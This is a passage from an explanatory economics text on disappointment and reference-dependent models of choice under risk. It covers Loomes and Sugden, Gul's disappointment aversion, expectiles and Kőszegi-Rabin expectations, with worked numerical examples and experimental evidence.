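The improvement therefore never lowers the gamble's value. In the example, the slope of D is 0.0003 times the size of the gap, so it is 0.96 at $3,200, the largest gap in the common-ratio choices, and passes 1 at about $3,333. If D continues from there as a straight line with slope 1, the common-ratio values stay the same, but the 40% and 60% chances of $20,000 become worth about $8,333 and $11,667.

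### Evidence on the curve

Violations of expected utility alone do not support this theory over its rivals. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, pointed out that much of the evidence came from experiments designed with conventional theory in mind, which did not test disappointment directly.

The curve's distinctive prediction is that people shy away from likely wins and are drawn to unlikely ones. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt examined data from two earlier experiments in which researchers first measured each person's utility and then the weight she gave to the better outcome of a gamble. They counted a person as disappointment-averse if that weight was below the outcome's true probability. Among 40 French students choosing between monetary gains, the disappointment-averse share rose steadily over five questions, from 37.5% where the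 chance of winning was lowest to 97.5% where it was highest. In a Spanish experiment about extra years of life, the share was 4.2% at a 10% chance of the better outcome, 74.5% at an even chance and 91.3% at a 90% chance.

Bell's model cannot produce this pattern, because a person with a positive k underweights the better outcome at every probability. Of the disappointment models that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's fitted, though Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt caution that their method was not designed to measure D. But the result for even chances is a problem for the theory, because a symmetric D cancels out there and people should have given the better outcome its full weight. Three-quarters gave it less. Disappointment may well grow faster than the gap and also weigh more than elation.

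### What the axioms require

Loomes and Sugden assumed their formula and worked out its consequences. Chauveau and Nalpas later looked for conditions on choices that would imply such a formula. Their paper, *A Theory of Disappointment*, keeps two standard requirements: that a person can rank all gambles consistently, and that tiny changes in a gamble do not abruptly change her ranking. It replaces full independence with conditions based on the zero-disappointment prize, the amount that would leave her neither disappointed nor elated.

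Choices can reveal that amount if she compares a gamble with its certainty equivalent after each is mixed half and half with the same sure sum. In the example, the certainty equivalent of an 80% chance of $4,000 is $2,970. If the added sum is $0, she prefers the mixture containing the gamble ($1,715 against $1,485). If it is $4,000, she prefers the mixture containing the certainty equivalent ($3,485 against $3,427). The axiom requires her preference to switch at exactly one sum in between, which here is $3,200, the gamble's expected utility. Mixing in other proportions moves the switching point slightly, so if the axiom requires the same point for every mixture, the example satisfies it only approximately.

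Two further axioms say where independence still holds:

- If one gamble has a higher zero-disappointment prize than another, it still does after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble. This makes the prior expectation an expected utility, even though her choices do not maximise expected utility.
- Her choices obey independence among gambles with the same zero-disappointment prize, because she judges them all against the same expectation.

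For example, she prefers a sure $3,200 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Mixing both options with a third gamble that also averages $3,200 cannot reverse this preference, but mixing both with a three-in-four chance of nothing can, because it lowers the expectation to $800. The first option is then worth $944 to her and the second $1,030.

In *Disappointment Models*, Chauveau and Nalpas revised the scheme so that an experimenter could test it without knowing u beforehand. They call two gambles strongly indifferent if a person finds the two gambles and every mixture of them equally good. In the models they study, this happens only if the gambles have the same certainty equivalent and expected utility. An experimenter can find a series of such pairs, use them to work out u to any desired accuracy, and then check whether independence holds among gambles with equal expected utility. A separate consistency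 axiom links the values of gambles whose expected utilities differ.

However, the revised axioms cover only part of Loomes and Sugden's theory. They require a person to prefer a sure amount to any gamble with the same expected utility, and they are meant to support models in which D is concave throughout. Someone who values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $1,030 prefers it to a sure $800, so she violates the axioms.

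## Gul's theory: the certainty equivalent as the expectation

Bell set the prior expectation at the average payoff, and Loomes and Sugden set it at the average utility. Either average can be well above what the gamble is worth to the person. With k = 0.5 in Bell's model, someone with an 80% chance of $4,000 expects $3,200 but would swap the gamble for anything over $2,880. If the gamble also included a tiny chance of $3,000, getting $3,000 would count as a disappointment, even though she would rather have it than the gamble.

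In *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, Gul (1991) avoided this mismatch by using the gamble's own certainty equivalent as the expectation. An outcome disappoints a person if she likes it less than the gamble, and elates her if she likes it more. Disappointing outcomes get 1+β times their normal weight. The parameter β is the only one Gul added to expected utility, which is the special case β = 0. A person with a positive β is disappointment-averse, and one with a β between −1 and 0 seeks elation.

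### The equation

Let V be the utility of the certainty equivalent. Then:

V = [sum of p·u(x) over elating outcomes + (1+β) × sum of p·u(x) over disappointing outcomes] ÷ [1 + β × probability of disappointment]

The bottom line makes the weights add up to one. V is on both sides of the equation, because one needs V to know which outcomes belong in which sum. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that exactly one V solves it, and that the equation is equivalent to a simpler one:

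average elation = (1+β) × average disappointment

Elation here is the surplus of utility above V, and disappointment is the shortfall below it. Each average is taken over the whole gamble, with outcomes on the other side of V counted as zero. The certainty equivalent is therefore the level at which average elation equals 1+β times average disappointment.

With two outcomes there is nothing to search for, since the better one elates and the worse one disappoints. If x has probability p and y is the smaller prize:

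V = [p·u(x) + (1+β)(1−p)·u(y)] ÷ [1 + β(1−p)]

With u(x) = x and β = 1, an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth $3,333, because the weight on $10,000 is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Winning exceeds that value by $6,667, twice the $3,333 by which losing falls short of it.

The weight on the better prize, p ÷ [1 + β(1−p)], is positive for every β above −1 and rises with p. Gul's model therefore satisfies dominance without needing an upper limit on β like the one on Bell's k. Even with a β of 9, a free 10% chance of $100 is worth $1.10. The expectation falls along with the gamble's value instead of staying at the average payoff. It can't fall below the gamble's worst outcome, because at that level no outcome would disappoint.

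### Finding which outcomes disappoint

A gamble with equal chances of $0, $3,600 and $10,000 has an average payoff of $4,533. To value it with u(x) = x and β = 1, we have to determine whether $3,600 is a disappointing outcome.

1. Suppose the certainty equivalent were exactly $3,600. The $10,000 prize would exceed it by $6,400, an average elation of $2,133. The $0 outcome would fall short by $3,600, an average disappointment of $1,200, which counts double and so comes to $2,400.
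2. Disappointment outweighs elation at that level, so the true certainty equivalent must be lower than $3,600. Winning $3,600 is therefore elating, and only $0 disappoints.
3. The top line of the equation is then (3,600 + 10,000) ÷ 3 = 4,533, and the bottom line is 1 + 1/3. The certainty equivalent is $3,400.
4. As a check, the surpluses of $200 and $6,600 average $2,267 over the three outcomes, and the shortfall of $3,400 averages $1,133, exactly half.

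With more outcomes, one repeats the first step for each until the certainty equivalent is pinned between two neighbours.

The answer depends on β. If β is 0.5, the disappointment in the first step comes to only $1,800, less than the elation, so the certainty equivalent is above $3,600. It works out at $3,850, which makes $3,600 a disappointment. The prize changes from pleasing to disappointing when β falls below about 0.78. A strongly disappointment-averse person is therefore pleased with a prize that would disappoint a less averse one, because she expected less. In Bell's theory and in Loomes and Sugden's, the expectation doesn't depend on how much disappointment hurts. Gul's does, but it still comes entirely from the gamble on offer and the person's own tastes, so an inherited expectation cannot affect it.

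### The common-ratio choices

When the only alternative to a prize is nothing and u(x) = x, the gamble's value is its average payoff divided by 1 + β times the chance of losing:

| Option | Average payoff | Divided by | Value if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 1 + 0.2β | $2,667 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | 1 + 0.75β | $429 |
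| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 1 + 0.8β | $444 |

A person with β = 1 takes the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. A person takes the sure $3,000 if 1 + 0.2β is greater than 3,200/3,000, which means β is above 1/3. She takes the $4,000 gamble in the second pair if 800 × (1 + 0.75β) is greater than 750 × (1 + 0.8β). This expands to 800 + 600β > 750 + 600β, which is true for any β, so every β above 1/3 gives the common-ratio pattern.

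The pattern comes from the chance of being disappointed. In the first pair, that chance is zero for one option and 20% for the other. In the second it is 75% and 80%, so the extra weight on disappointment reduces both values by a similar factor, and the person chooses the option with the higher average payoff. If the averages are equal, the reversal disappears, as it does in Bell's basic model. For example, a person with a straight-line u and β = 1 prefers a sure $3,000 to a 75% chance of $4,000. She also values an 18.75% chance of $4,000 at $414, less than a 25% chance of $3,000, so she prefers the $3,000 option in both pairs.

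### How the axioms weaken independence

Gul derived his formula from conditions on choices. He kept the standard requirements of a consistent ranking without abrupt jumps. In place of independence he put two narrower axioms, which Routledge and Zin (2003), in *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices*, restate:

- **Weak independence:** mixing two gambles in the same proportion with the same sure amount preserves the preference between them, provided that both are equally likely to disappoint and that the mixing does not make a disappointing outcome elating or the reverse.
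- **Symmetry:** the person values outcomes on the same utility scale whether they disappoint or elate. If she prefers one gamble to another when an added chance of the best possible prize makes all their outcomes disappointing, she must also prefer it when an added chance of the worst possible prize makes them all elating.

For example, someone with a straight-line u and β = 1 prefers an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, worth $3,333 to her, to an even chance of $5,000 or $2,000, worth $3,000. Each gamble disappoints half the time. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she plays the gamble or receives $3,000 instead. In both mixtures the higher prize still elates and the lower one still disappoints, so weak independence requires her to keep her preference. She does, because the first mixture is worth $3,143 to her and the second $3,000. The axiom doesn't apply to the common-ratio choices,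 because a sure $3,000 never disappoints and an 80% chance of $4,000 disappoints a fifth of the time.

Gul's axioms also imply betweenness, which means that a person who finds two gambles equally good finds every probability mixture of them equally good too. With β = 1, an 80% chance of $4,000 is as good as a sure $2,667, and so is a coin toss between the two. The toss gives her a 50% chance of getting $2,667, which equals her expectation and so brings neither elation nor disappointment, and it halves her chances of elation and disappointment from the gamble. Loomes and Sugden's theory violates betweenness. In the example with c = 0.00015, the gamble is worth $2,970, but a coin toss between the gamble and a sure $2,970 is worth $2,991.

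Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people obey betweenness. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt cite Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, who found systematic violations in 1994, and Pavlo Blavatskyy, who showed in 2006 that random errors could explain most of the violations reported until then. When Camerer and Ho allowed for random error in their data, Gul's model fitted about as well as prospect theory. It fitted badly in a 1994 study by John Hey and Chris Orme, whose estimates of β were positive for some people and negative for others.

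### Small stakes and risk aversion

For a 50–50 bet to win or lose an amount s, a person with a straight-line u has a certainty equivalent of −βs ÷ (2+β). With β = 1, a bet to win or lose $100 is as bad as a sure loss of $33.33. This loss is a fixed share of the stake, so a positive β produces first-order risk aversion. She accepts a 50–50 bet only if the possible gain is more than 1+β times the possible loss. She therefore refuses the small bet in Rabin's proof if β is even slightly above 0.1, but, as in Bell's model, the absurd conclusion about large bets doesn't follow.

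Curvature in u adds little when stakes are low. Someone with $10,000, square-root utility and β = 1 dislikes a 50–50 bet to win or lose $100 as much as a sure loss of $33.56, barely more than with a straight-line u. For a $1,000 stake, the equivalent loss is about $356, slightly more than ten times as large. Over a small enough range, any smooth utility function is almost a straight line, so β alone determines her attitude to very small bets.

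This explains Gul's result that risk aversion implies disappointment aversion. If β is −0.5, the same formula gives a bet for $1 a value of about +33 cents. However concave u is, the love of elation outweighs that concavity when the bet is small enough. A person who dislikes every fair gamble must therefore have a β of at least zero. Gul's definition of disappointment aversion includes zero, so the result also covers ordinary expected utility.

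A disappointment-averse person can still seek risk. With u(x) = x² and β = 1, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $57.74, more than its average payoff of $50. Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, note that risk aversion in Gul's model also requires a concave u. This is because β changes the weight of disappointing outcomes relative to elating ones, but not the relative weights of two elating outcomes. If a gamble's two highest prizes both exceed the certainty equivalent, only the curve of u determines whether the person dislikes spreading them further apart.

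First-order risk aversion also depends on the person having no other large risk. Suppose she already holds an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, worth $3,333 to her with β = 1, and someone adds a separate coin toss to win or lose $100. Her possible outcomes become $10,100, $9,900, $100 and −$100. The first two still elate her and the other two still disappoint her, so the $100 gains and losses cancel within each pair. The combined gamble is therefore still worth $3,333 to her, although the coin toss alone would be worth −$33.33.

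### A lower threshold for disappointment

Routledge and Zin wanted a model of stock and bond prices, where people's overall risks are seldom small enough for Gul's effect at certainty to matter. They proposed generalised disappointment aversion, in which an outcome disappoints only if it falls below a fraction δ of the certainty equivalent. If μ is the certainty equivalent:

u(μ) = expected utility − β × average shortfall of utility below u(δμ)

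Setting δ = 1 gives Gul's model, and setting β = 0 gives expected utility.

Suppose a person has a straight-line u, β = 1 and δ = 0.8. An even chance of $1,100 or $900 has an average of $1,000, and neither outcome is below $800 (0.8 × $1,000), so she values it at $1,000. In Gul's model, with the same β, it is worth $967. With an even chance of $1,500 or $500, the worse outcome is disappointing, so the equation becomes μ = 1,000 − 0.5 × (0.8μ − 500). This gives a value of $893, compared with $833 in Gul's model.

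She is neutral towards small risks around a sure amount and becomes risk-averse once a bad result would fall far enough below what she expected. A total loss is always below the threshold, so β × δ replaces β in each of the common-ratio gambles, and the common-ratio pattern still appears when that product exceeds 1/3. But weak independence no longer implies betweenness for every value of δ, so Routledge and Zin assume betweenness separately.

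### Calculating the value without solving for it

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, replaced Gul's equation with a direct formula. For each possible level z, the formula uses a utility function that follows u up to z and continues from there with u's slope divided by 1+β. Ordinary expected utility with this function gives a certainty equivalent for the gamble. Gul's certainty equivalent is the lowest of these if β is positive and the highest if β is negative.

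For an 80% chance of $4,000, with a straight-line u and β = 1, the calculation gives:

| Level z at which the slope halves | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| $0 | $3,200 |
| $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,800 |
| $2,667 | $2,667 |
| $3,000 | $2,800 |
| $4,000 | $3,200 |

The lowest value is $2,667, as before. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that a cautious person might more plausibly reason this way than by solving an equation whose answer appears on both sides. When someone with a positive β chooses from a convex and compact set of options (roughly, one that includes every mixture of its members and has no missing edges), her best choice is also the best choice of some expected-utility maximizer with a more concave utility function. The larger, practical benefit is that an economist can therefore draw conclusions about her choice by solving an ordinary expected-utility problem.

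The formula works because Gul's model with a positive β satisfies negative certainty independence, an axiom David Dillenberger proposed in 2010. Under this axiom, if a person likes a gamble at least as much as a sure amount, mixing both with the same third gamble can never make her prefer the option with the sure amount. Certainty can only add to an option's appeal, so a positive β permits the common-ratio effect but rules out its reverse, which Blavatskyy and colleagues found in a minority of experiments. Under Gul's model, those results can come only from error or from people who seek elation.

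Bellini and colleagues prove that, for a positive β, Gul's value is also the lowest expected utility that can be obtained by choosing one event and multiplying its odds by 1+β. They compare this to a game against a hostile Nature that can make one event more likely. In the gamble on $0, $3,600 or $10,000 with β = 1, doubling the weight on $0 gives an average of $3,400, and doubling it on both $0 and $3,600 gives $3,440. The certainty equivalent is the lower figure, and this method doesn't require knowing in advance which outcomes disappoint.

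### Expectiles

Bellini and colleagues found that Gul's value was already familiar in statistics as an expectile. Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced expectiles in 1987 as a variation on the average. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, the α-expectile of an uncertain quantity is the number v for which:

α × average surplus above v = (1−α) × average shortfall below v

At α = 1/2, surpluses and shortfalls count equally and v is the ordinary average. Gul's value is the expectile of utility with α = 1 ÷ (2+β), so β = 1 corresponds to α = 1/3. For an even chance of $9,000 or nothing, the 1/3-expectile is $3,000. The average surplus over $3,000 is half of $6,000, or $3,000, and the average shortfall is half of $3,000, or $1,500. A third of the average surplus and two-thirds of the average shortfall both equal $1,000.

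The expectile is also the best single guess for someone who wants to minimize her average penalty, when the penalty is the square of her error, multiplied by 1+β if the outcome falls below her guess. With β = 1, guessing $3,000 for that gamble gives an average penalty of 27 million, against 30.4 million for guessing the average of $4,500 and 28.5 million for guessing $2,000. The expectation in Gul's theory can therefore be read as the forecast of someone who dislikes overestimating more than underestimating.

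Bellini and colleagues used this connection to write axioms that state the attitude to disappointment directly, whereas Gul's axioms leave it to be worked out from the formula. Their central axiom, disappointment hedging, concerns three bets on the same events. If X and Y are equally good, and W disappoints exactly when X does, then averaging W with X must be no better than averaging W with Y.

For instance, let X pay $300 on heads and Y pay $300 on tails. With a linear u and β = 1, each is worth $100. Let W pay $600 on heads. Half of W plus half of X pays $450 on heads and nothing on tails, and is worth $150. Half of W plus half of Y pays $300 on heads and $150 on tails, and is worth $200, because Y pays on tails, when W disappoints. A person who seeks elation prefers the mix of W and X, which pays only on heads.

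These axioms don't require the outcomes to be amounts of money. In one of Bellini and colleagues' examples, a person chooses a form of exercise before she knows how busy her week will be. Running is tolerable even in a busy week, while rock climbing is exhilarating in a quiet week and frustrating in a busy one. A disappointment-averse person is drawn to running and an elation-seeker to climbing. The person must still be able to rank the outcomes on a continuous scale, so that for any two outcomes there is another whose utility lies midway between them.

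The same mathematics suggests how someone might form such an expectation. Suppose she faces the same gamble repeatedly and adjusts her estimate of its value after each result, moving 1+β times as far for a bad surprise as for a good one of the same size. Bellini and colleagues prove that if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, her estimate settles on the expectile. They cite evidence that dopamine neurons respond to the gap between actual and expected rewards. They also cite a 2004 study in which Parkinson's patients learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good ones when on it. This evidence makes unequal learning plausible, but it doesn't show that unequal learning causes disappointment aversion in people who read the odds of a gamble they will play once.

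### Measuring β

To measure β, a researcher must separate its effect from that of the curvature of u. Bellini and colleagues propose doing this with three coin tosses and one further bet. Suppose a person values an even chance of $900 or nothing at $300, an even chance of $900 or $300 at $500, and an even chance of $300 or nothing at $100. In Gul's theory, the utility of $300 must then lie exactly midway between those of $100 and $500, whatever the shape of u. The researcher then asks what chance P of $500, with $100 otherwise, the person would find as good as a sure $300. β equals (2P−1) ÷ (1−P), so it is 1 if P is two-thirds and 0, as in expected utility, if P is one half.

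Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt had already obtained estimates with a different method. Their data on money came from the experiment with 40 French students. The experimenter first found the amount x₁ that made a student indifferent between a two-thirds chance of x₁, with nothing otherwise, and a two-thirds chance of 1,000 francs, with 500 francs otherwise. The experimenter then replaced the 1,000 francs with x₁ to find x₂, and continued in this way up to x₆. The better outcome has the same probability in every question, so β affects every step equally, and the amounts are equally spaced in utility.

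The experimenter then asked what chance of getting x₆, with 1,000 francs otherwise, was as good as a sure amount in between. If the sure amount is x₃, which is halfway up the scale, x₆ must have a weight of one half. A person who requires a 60% chance of x₆ therefore has a β of (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Each student answered five such questions about gains and five about losses. Gul's theory predicts that all of a student's answers will imply the same β, apart from random error. A student with β = 1 should require about a 29% chance in place of x₁, 67% in place of x₃ and 91% in place of x₅. Answers of 15%, 60% and 95% would imply βs of about −0.1, 0.5 and 2.8.

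The students' answers resembled the second set. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt rejected a constant β for gains, for losses and for years of life. The data on years of life came from 51 Spanish students who made hypothetical medical choices. For losses, the share of people with a positive β rose from 5% in the first question to 72.5% in the last, and the rise for gains was similar. β was also higher for gains than for losses, although only the questions about gains carried a chance of real payment.

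Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt described the pattern by fitting a curve in which β grows exponentially with the chance of the better outcome. For monetary gains, their median coefficients give a β of about 0.1 when that chance is 10%, 1.2 when it is 50% and 3.2 when it is 90%. For years of life, the figures are about −0.6, 0.2 and 1.5. These figures are rough because the coefficients varied widely between people and the curve fitted the monetary gains less well than the other data.

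A single β cannot reproduce this, for the same reason that Bell's single k cannot. With a positive β and a straight-line u, nobody would pay even the average payoff for a long shot, yet many people do. Letting β vary with the odds would fit such behaviour better, but Gul's theory was attractive because it added only one parameter.

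## Comparing an outcome with everything that was expected

Bell compares a gamble's outcomes with its average payoff, Loomes and Sugden with its expected utility, and Gul with its certainty equivalent, so each model reduces the gamble to a single number. But someone who has equal chances of $0, $50 and $100 and gets $50 may be glad it wasn't nothing and sorry it wasn't $100. *Expectations, Disappointment, and Rank-Dependent Probability Weighting* (Delquié and Cillo, 2006) models disappointment and elation by comparing the outcome with the gamble's other individual outcomes, so it needs no single expected level.

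Suppose each dollar of disappointment has a weight of 0.6 and each dollar of elation 0.2, and each comparison is weighted by the probability of the outcome she did not get. Getting $50 then brings $3.33 of elation (a third of 0.2 × 50) and $10 of disappointment (a third of 0.6 × 50). In Bell's model, the $50 brings neither because it equals the average payoff.

With three outcomes, comparing all pairs therefore gives a larger deduction than measuring from the average. For this gamble, the deduction is 22.2k instead of 16.7k, and the extra 5.6k is the disappointment of getting the middle prize.

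Some evidence suggests that people have mixed feelings of this kind. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) cites a 2004 study in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $5 or $9 reported both positive and negative emotions. They may have compared the $5 with each possible outcome, but they could also have been pleased to be $5 richer and disappointed to get less than a single expected amount of $7.

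### Separating the gamble from the expectation

In Delquié and Cillo's model, the gamble is its own standard of comparison. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (the author of the proof about small bets) allowed the two to differ. According to Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a person who gets w after expecting r has a total utility of:

m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

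The first term, consumption utility, is the ordinary utility of the outcome, and the second is the gain-loss term. In its simplest form, μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ, so η is the weight on gains and losses relative to consumption utility, and λ, which is greater than 1, is the degree of loss aversion. A fuller form adds diminishing sensitivity, so each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If she expected a gamble instead of a fixed amount, she compares w with each amount she might have got and weights each comparison by the probability she gave that amount.

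In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is what a person believed in the recent past, up to shortly before the outcome. Someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will revise her beliefs immediately, but they assume that five minutes later she still feels its absence as a loss. The theory can therefore account for expectations carried over from the past, which the earlier models could not. To limit which expectations the theory allows, they assume that people correctly foresee the odds and their own choices.

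When a person faces exactly the gamble she expected, the two-outcome case reduces to Bell's formula. Suppose the gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, and let m(w) = w. With probability p(1−p), she gets x and compares it with y, which is a gain of η(x−y). With the same probability, she gets y and compares it with x, which is a loss of ηλ(x−y). Weighted by these probabilities, the gain and loss sum to −η(λ−1)p(1−p)(x−y), which is Bell's deduction with k = η(λ−1). For any number of outcomes, Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the deduction is half of k times the average distance between two independent draws from the gamble. In the example with $0, $50 and $100, the average distance is $44.40.

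### An insurance decision

Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55, an example that Kőszegi and Rabin use. Let m(w) = w, η = 1 and λ = 2. Her total utility depends on what she expected as well as on what she does:

| What she expected | If she insures | If she goes uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| To pay nothing | −165 | −150 |
| To insure | −55 | −67.50 |
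| To go uninsured | −87.50 | −75 |

If the problem is a complete surprise, she expected to pay nothing, and the first row applies. The premium then feels like a loss, just as the $100 would, so she goes uninsured, which costs less on average. With diminishing sensitivity, she might decline even a premium below $50, because losing $100 would feel less than twice as bad as losing $50.

If she saw the decision coming, she will have made a plan. A personal equilibrium is a plan that she would carry out if she had expected to. Insuring is one because, when she expects to pay the premium, insuring is worth −55 to her and going uninsured is worth −67.50. Going uninsured is also one because, when she expects to bear the risk, going uninsured is worth −75 and insuring is worth −87.50.

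Kőszegi and Rabin assume she picks the best of the plans she knows she would carry out, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. Here she plans to insure, because −55 is better than −75. A premium she has planned for no longer feels like a loss, but a $100 bill would, even if she knew it might come.

The third concept, choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, applies when she commits to a choice long before the outcome. Her expectation then has time to adapt to that choice, so she compares −55 with −75 directly and insures.

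The last two concepts lead to different choices at a premium of $65. If she can commit early, she insures, since −65 is better than −75. If she decides at the last moment, she won't follow through on a plan to insure, because once she expects to spend $65 she would rather take the gamble (−52.50) than pay (−65). She foresees this, so she expects the risk and ends up with −75. The most she will pay is $50 if the decision is a surprise, $60 if she has planned for it and $75 if she can commit herself. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that insurance on a rented car or skis is closest to the second case, and that most other insurance fits the third.

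They also calculated an example with curved functions for someone with about $1 million who faces a coin toss to win or lose $100. She would pay $9 to avoid the toss if she had expected to keep exactly $1 million and the toss surprised her, $48 if she had planned for the decision, and $71 if she could commit to a choice in advance. If she had expected to be $100 richer, she would need $33 to give up the toss, since only winning would spare her a loss. She would pay between about $128,000 and $139,000 to avoid a toss to win or lose $500,000, whatever she had expected, because consumption utility dominates at that scale.

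Real insurance choices are harder to fit. Kőszegi and Rabin describe homeowners who paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. Only about 5% made a claim in a given year, so the extra cover was worth $25 on average. In the choice-acclimating version with straight lines, a person buys it only if k is above about 3.2, far above the limit of 1 that dominance sets in Bell's model. Someone who overestimated the chance of a claim would buy it at a lower k, but Kőszegi and Rabin use the true probabilities and acknowledge that their model will wrongly predict some choices about insurance against unlikely losses.

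### Shopping with expectations

The 2006 paper applies the same reasoning to a shopper who feels gains and losses in shoes and in money separately. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her as consumption, with η = 1 and λ = 2. If she expected to buy nothing, she will pay up to $40, because the money feels like a loss and the shoes only like a gain. If she was sure she would buy them for $30, she will pay up to $70, because going home without them would now feel like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. The expected price also matters, through a comparison effect. If she had expected to pay $45 instead of $30, she would pay up to $75, because the same price would exceed her expectation by less.

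This freedom to choose the expectation and the solution concept creates problems. O'Donoghue and Sprenger complain that researchers often pay too little attention to which concept suits a situation, and that they use the choice-acclimating version most because it is the easiest to work with. Expectations are also hard to observe, so almost any choice could seem consistent with the theory. Freeman's *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence* (2013) addressed this problem by characterising all the model's testable implications when expectations are unobservable.

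### The common-ratio choices

The timing of the decision also matters for the choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and for the choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Again let m(w) = w and η = 1. A person who can commit values the four options as in Bell's model, so she makes both majority choices if λ is between about 1.31 and 1.65.

A person who makes a plan but decides at the last moment needs a higher λ to choose the sure $3,000. Once she expects that amount, the gamble has an average payoff of $3,200, with an 80% chance of a $1,000 gain and a 20% chance of a $3,000 loss relative to what she expected. The gamble's total utility is 4,000 − 600λ, so she keeps to the sure amount only if λ is at least 1.67. In the second pair, she plans to take the chance of $4,000, and follows through, if λ is below about 3.67.

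The two ranges don't overlap. The conventional estimate that losses weigh about twice as much as gains corresponds to a λ of 3 here, since a lost dollar then counts as 1 + 3 = 4 and a gained dollar as 1 + 1 = 2. At this value, someone who plans shows the common-ratio pattern, but someone who commits takes the safer option both times. Someone who arrives expecting nothing takes the riskier option both times, because every prize is a pure gain and only the averages matter. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that subjects in most experiments have little idea what they will be asked, so they may show less aversion to small risks than if they had expected the choice.

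### Expected and unexpected risks

Comparison with a whole distribution leads to a prediction that none of the single-number models makes. Suppose a person can keep what she has or take a 50–50 bet that would cost her $100 if she lost. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the prize she requires depends on the risk she had expected. O'Donoghue and Sprenger give a general formula, which yields:

| What she expected | Smallest prize she accepts |
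|---|---|
| No change | $150 |
| An even chance of gaining or losing $50 | $125 |
| An even chance of gaining or losing $100 | $100 |

All three expectations average zero, so she would require $150 each time if she compared outcomes only with the average. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, expecting risk makes the safe option less attractive. Keeping what she has is painless if she expected no change, but if she expected to win or lose $100, she misses a possible gain and avoids a possible loss. The missed gain matters more to her than the avoided loss, so the safe option is worth −50 to her, the same as the bet she expected.

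Kőszegi and Rabin call this an endowment effect for risk, meaning that a person is less keen to get rid of a risk she expected than to avoid the same risk when it is unexpected. In 2007 they knew of little evidence on the question, but experimenters have since tested it directly. Expecting a risk makes her more willing to bear it, but no happier. Her total utility is −50 either way, and she would have been better off never expecting the risk.

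In Gul's model, someone who already holds a large gamble can also be neutral towards a small extra bet. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, she only needs to have expected the large gamble. But almost everyone expects large risks to their income, health and savings. If people counted all of these, they would be close to neutral towards any small bet, and the theory would no longer explain why they refuse such bets. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this and rely on narrow bracketing, the tendency to consider each decision in isolation, though they note that little is known about how much people do this.

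### Dominance and probability weighting

Like Bell's model, the choice-acclimating version predicts violations of dominance if k is above 1. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that, with η = 1, the version with straight-line gains and losses satisfies dominance if and only if λ is between 0 and 2. They note that many applications use a λ of 2 or more. The usual two-to-one loss aversion always puts k above the limit of 1, because making 1 + ηλ twice 1 + η requires k to equal 1 + η.

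Kőszegi and Rabin defend the prediction as an extreme form of a real tendency. They cite the suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off by making it harder to bear staying in prison. They also cite experiments by Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu in which people valued a risky option below its worst outcome. The other two concepts don't have this problem, because they treat a person's expectation as fixed by the time she chooses, and a better gamble always compares better with a fixed expectation.

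Masatlioglu and Raymond also found that the choice-acclimating version is closely related to theories with a quite different psychology. In rank-dependent utility, a person distorts the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. In quadratic utility, she gives a score to every pair of outcomes and averages the scores. A person's preferences fit both theories if and only if they fit the choice-acclimating version within the dominance limit. With η = 1, the equivalent distortion of a probability z is:

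w(z) = (2 − λ)z + (λ − 1)z²

If λ is 2, this is z². For the gamble on $0, $50 or $100, the chance of getting at least $50 falls from 2/3 to 4/9, and the chance of getting $100 falls from 1/3 to 1/9. Each step adds $50, so the gamble is worth 50 × 4/9 + 50 × 1/9, or $27.80, which is the $50 average minus the $22.20 deduction. As in the flexible version of Bell's model, we can't tell from choices alone whether someone dreads disappointment or distorts probabilities, and here that holds for gambles with any number of outcomes. Delquié and Cillo had found the same link to probability weighting in their model.

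The link makes decades of older experiments relevant. When λ is above 1, w(z) is below z for every probability z between 0 and 1, so a person undervalues long shots as well as likely wins. Masatlioglu and Raymond note that much of the evidence contradicts this shape. Bell's model with a fixed k and Gul's with a fixed β fail in the same way.

A person whose choices fit both this version and Gul's theory on all gambles must be an expected-utility maximizer. The same is true of this version and the earlier theories that measure disappointment from expected utility. This version and Gul's theory differ in how they treat mixtures of gambles. With η = 1 and λ = 2, an even chance of $100 or nothing is as good to a person as a sure $25. If a coin toss decides which of the two she gets, the toss must be as good as either under Gul's theory. In the choice-acclimating version it is worth only $18.75,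 because she now compares three possible outcomes with one another. An experiment that measures only the certainty equivalents of two-outcome gambles cannot reveal this difference.

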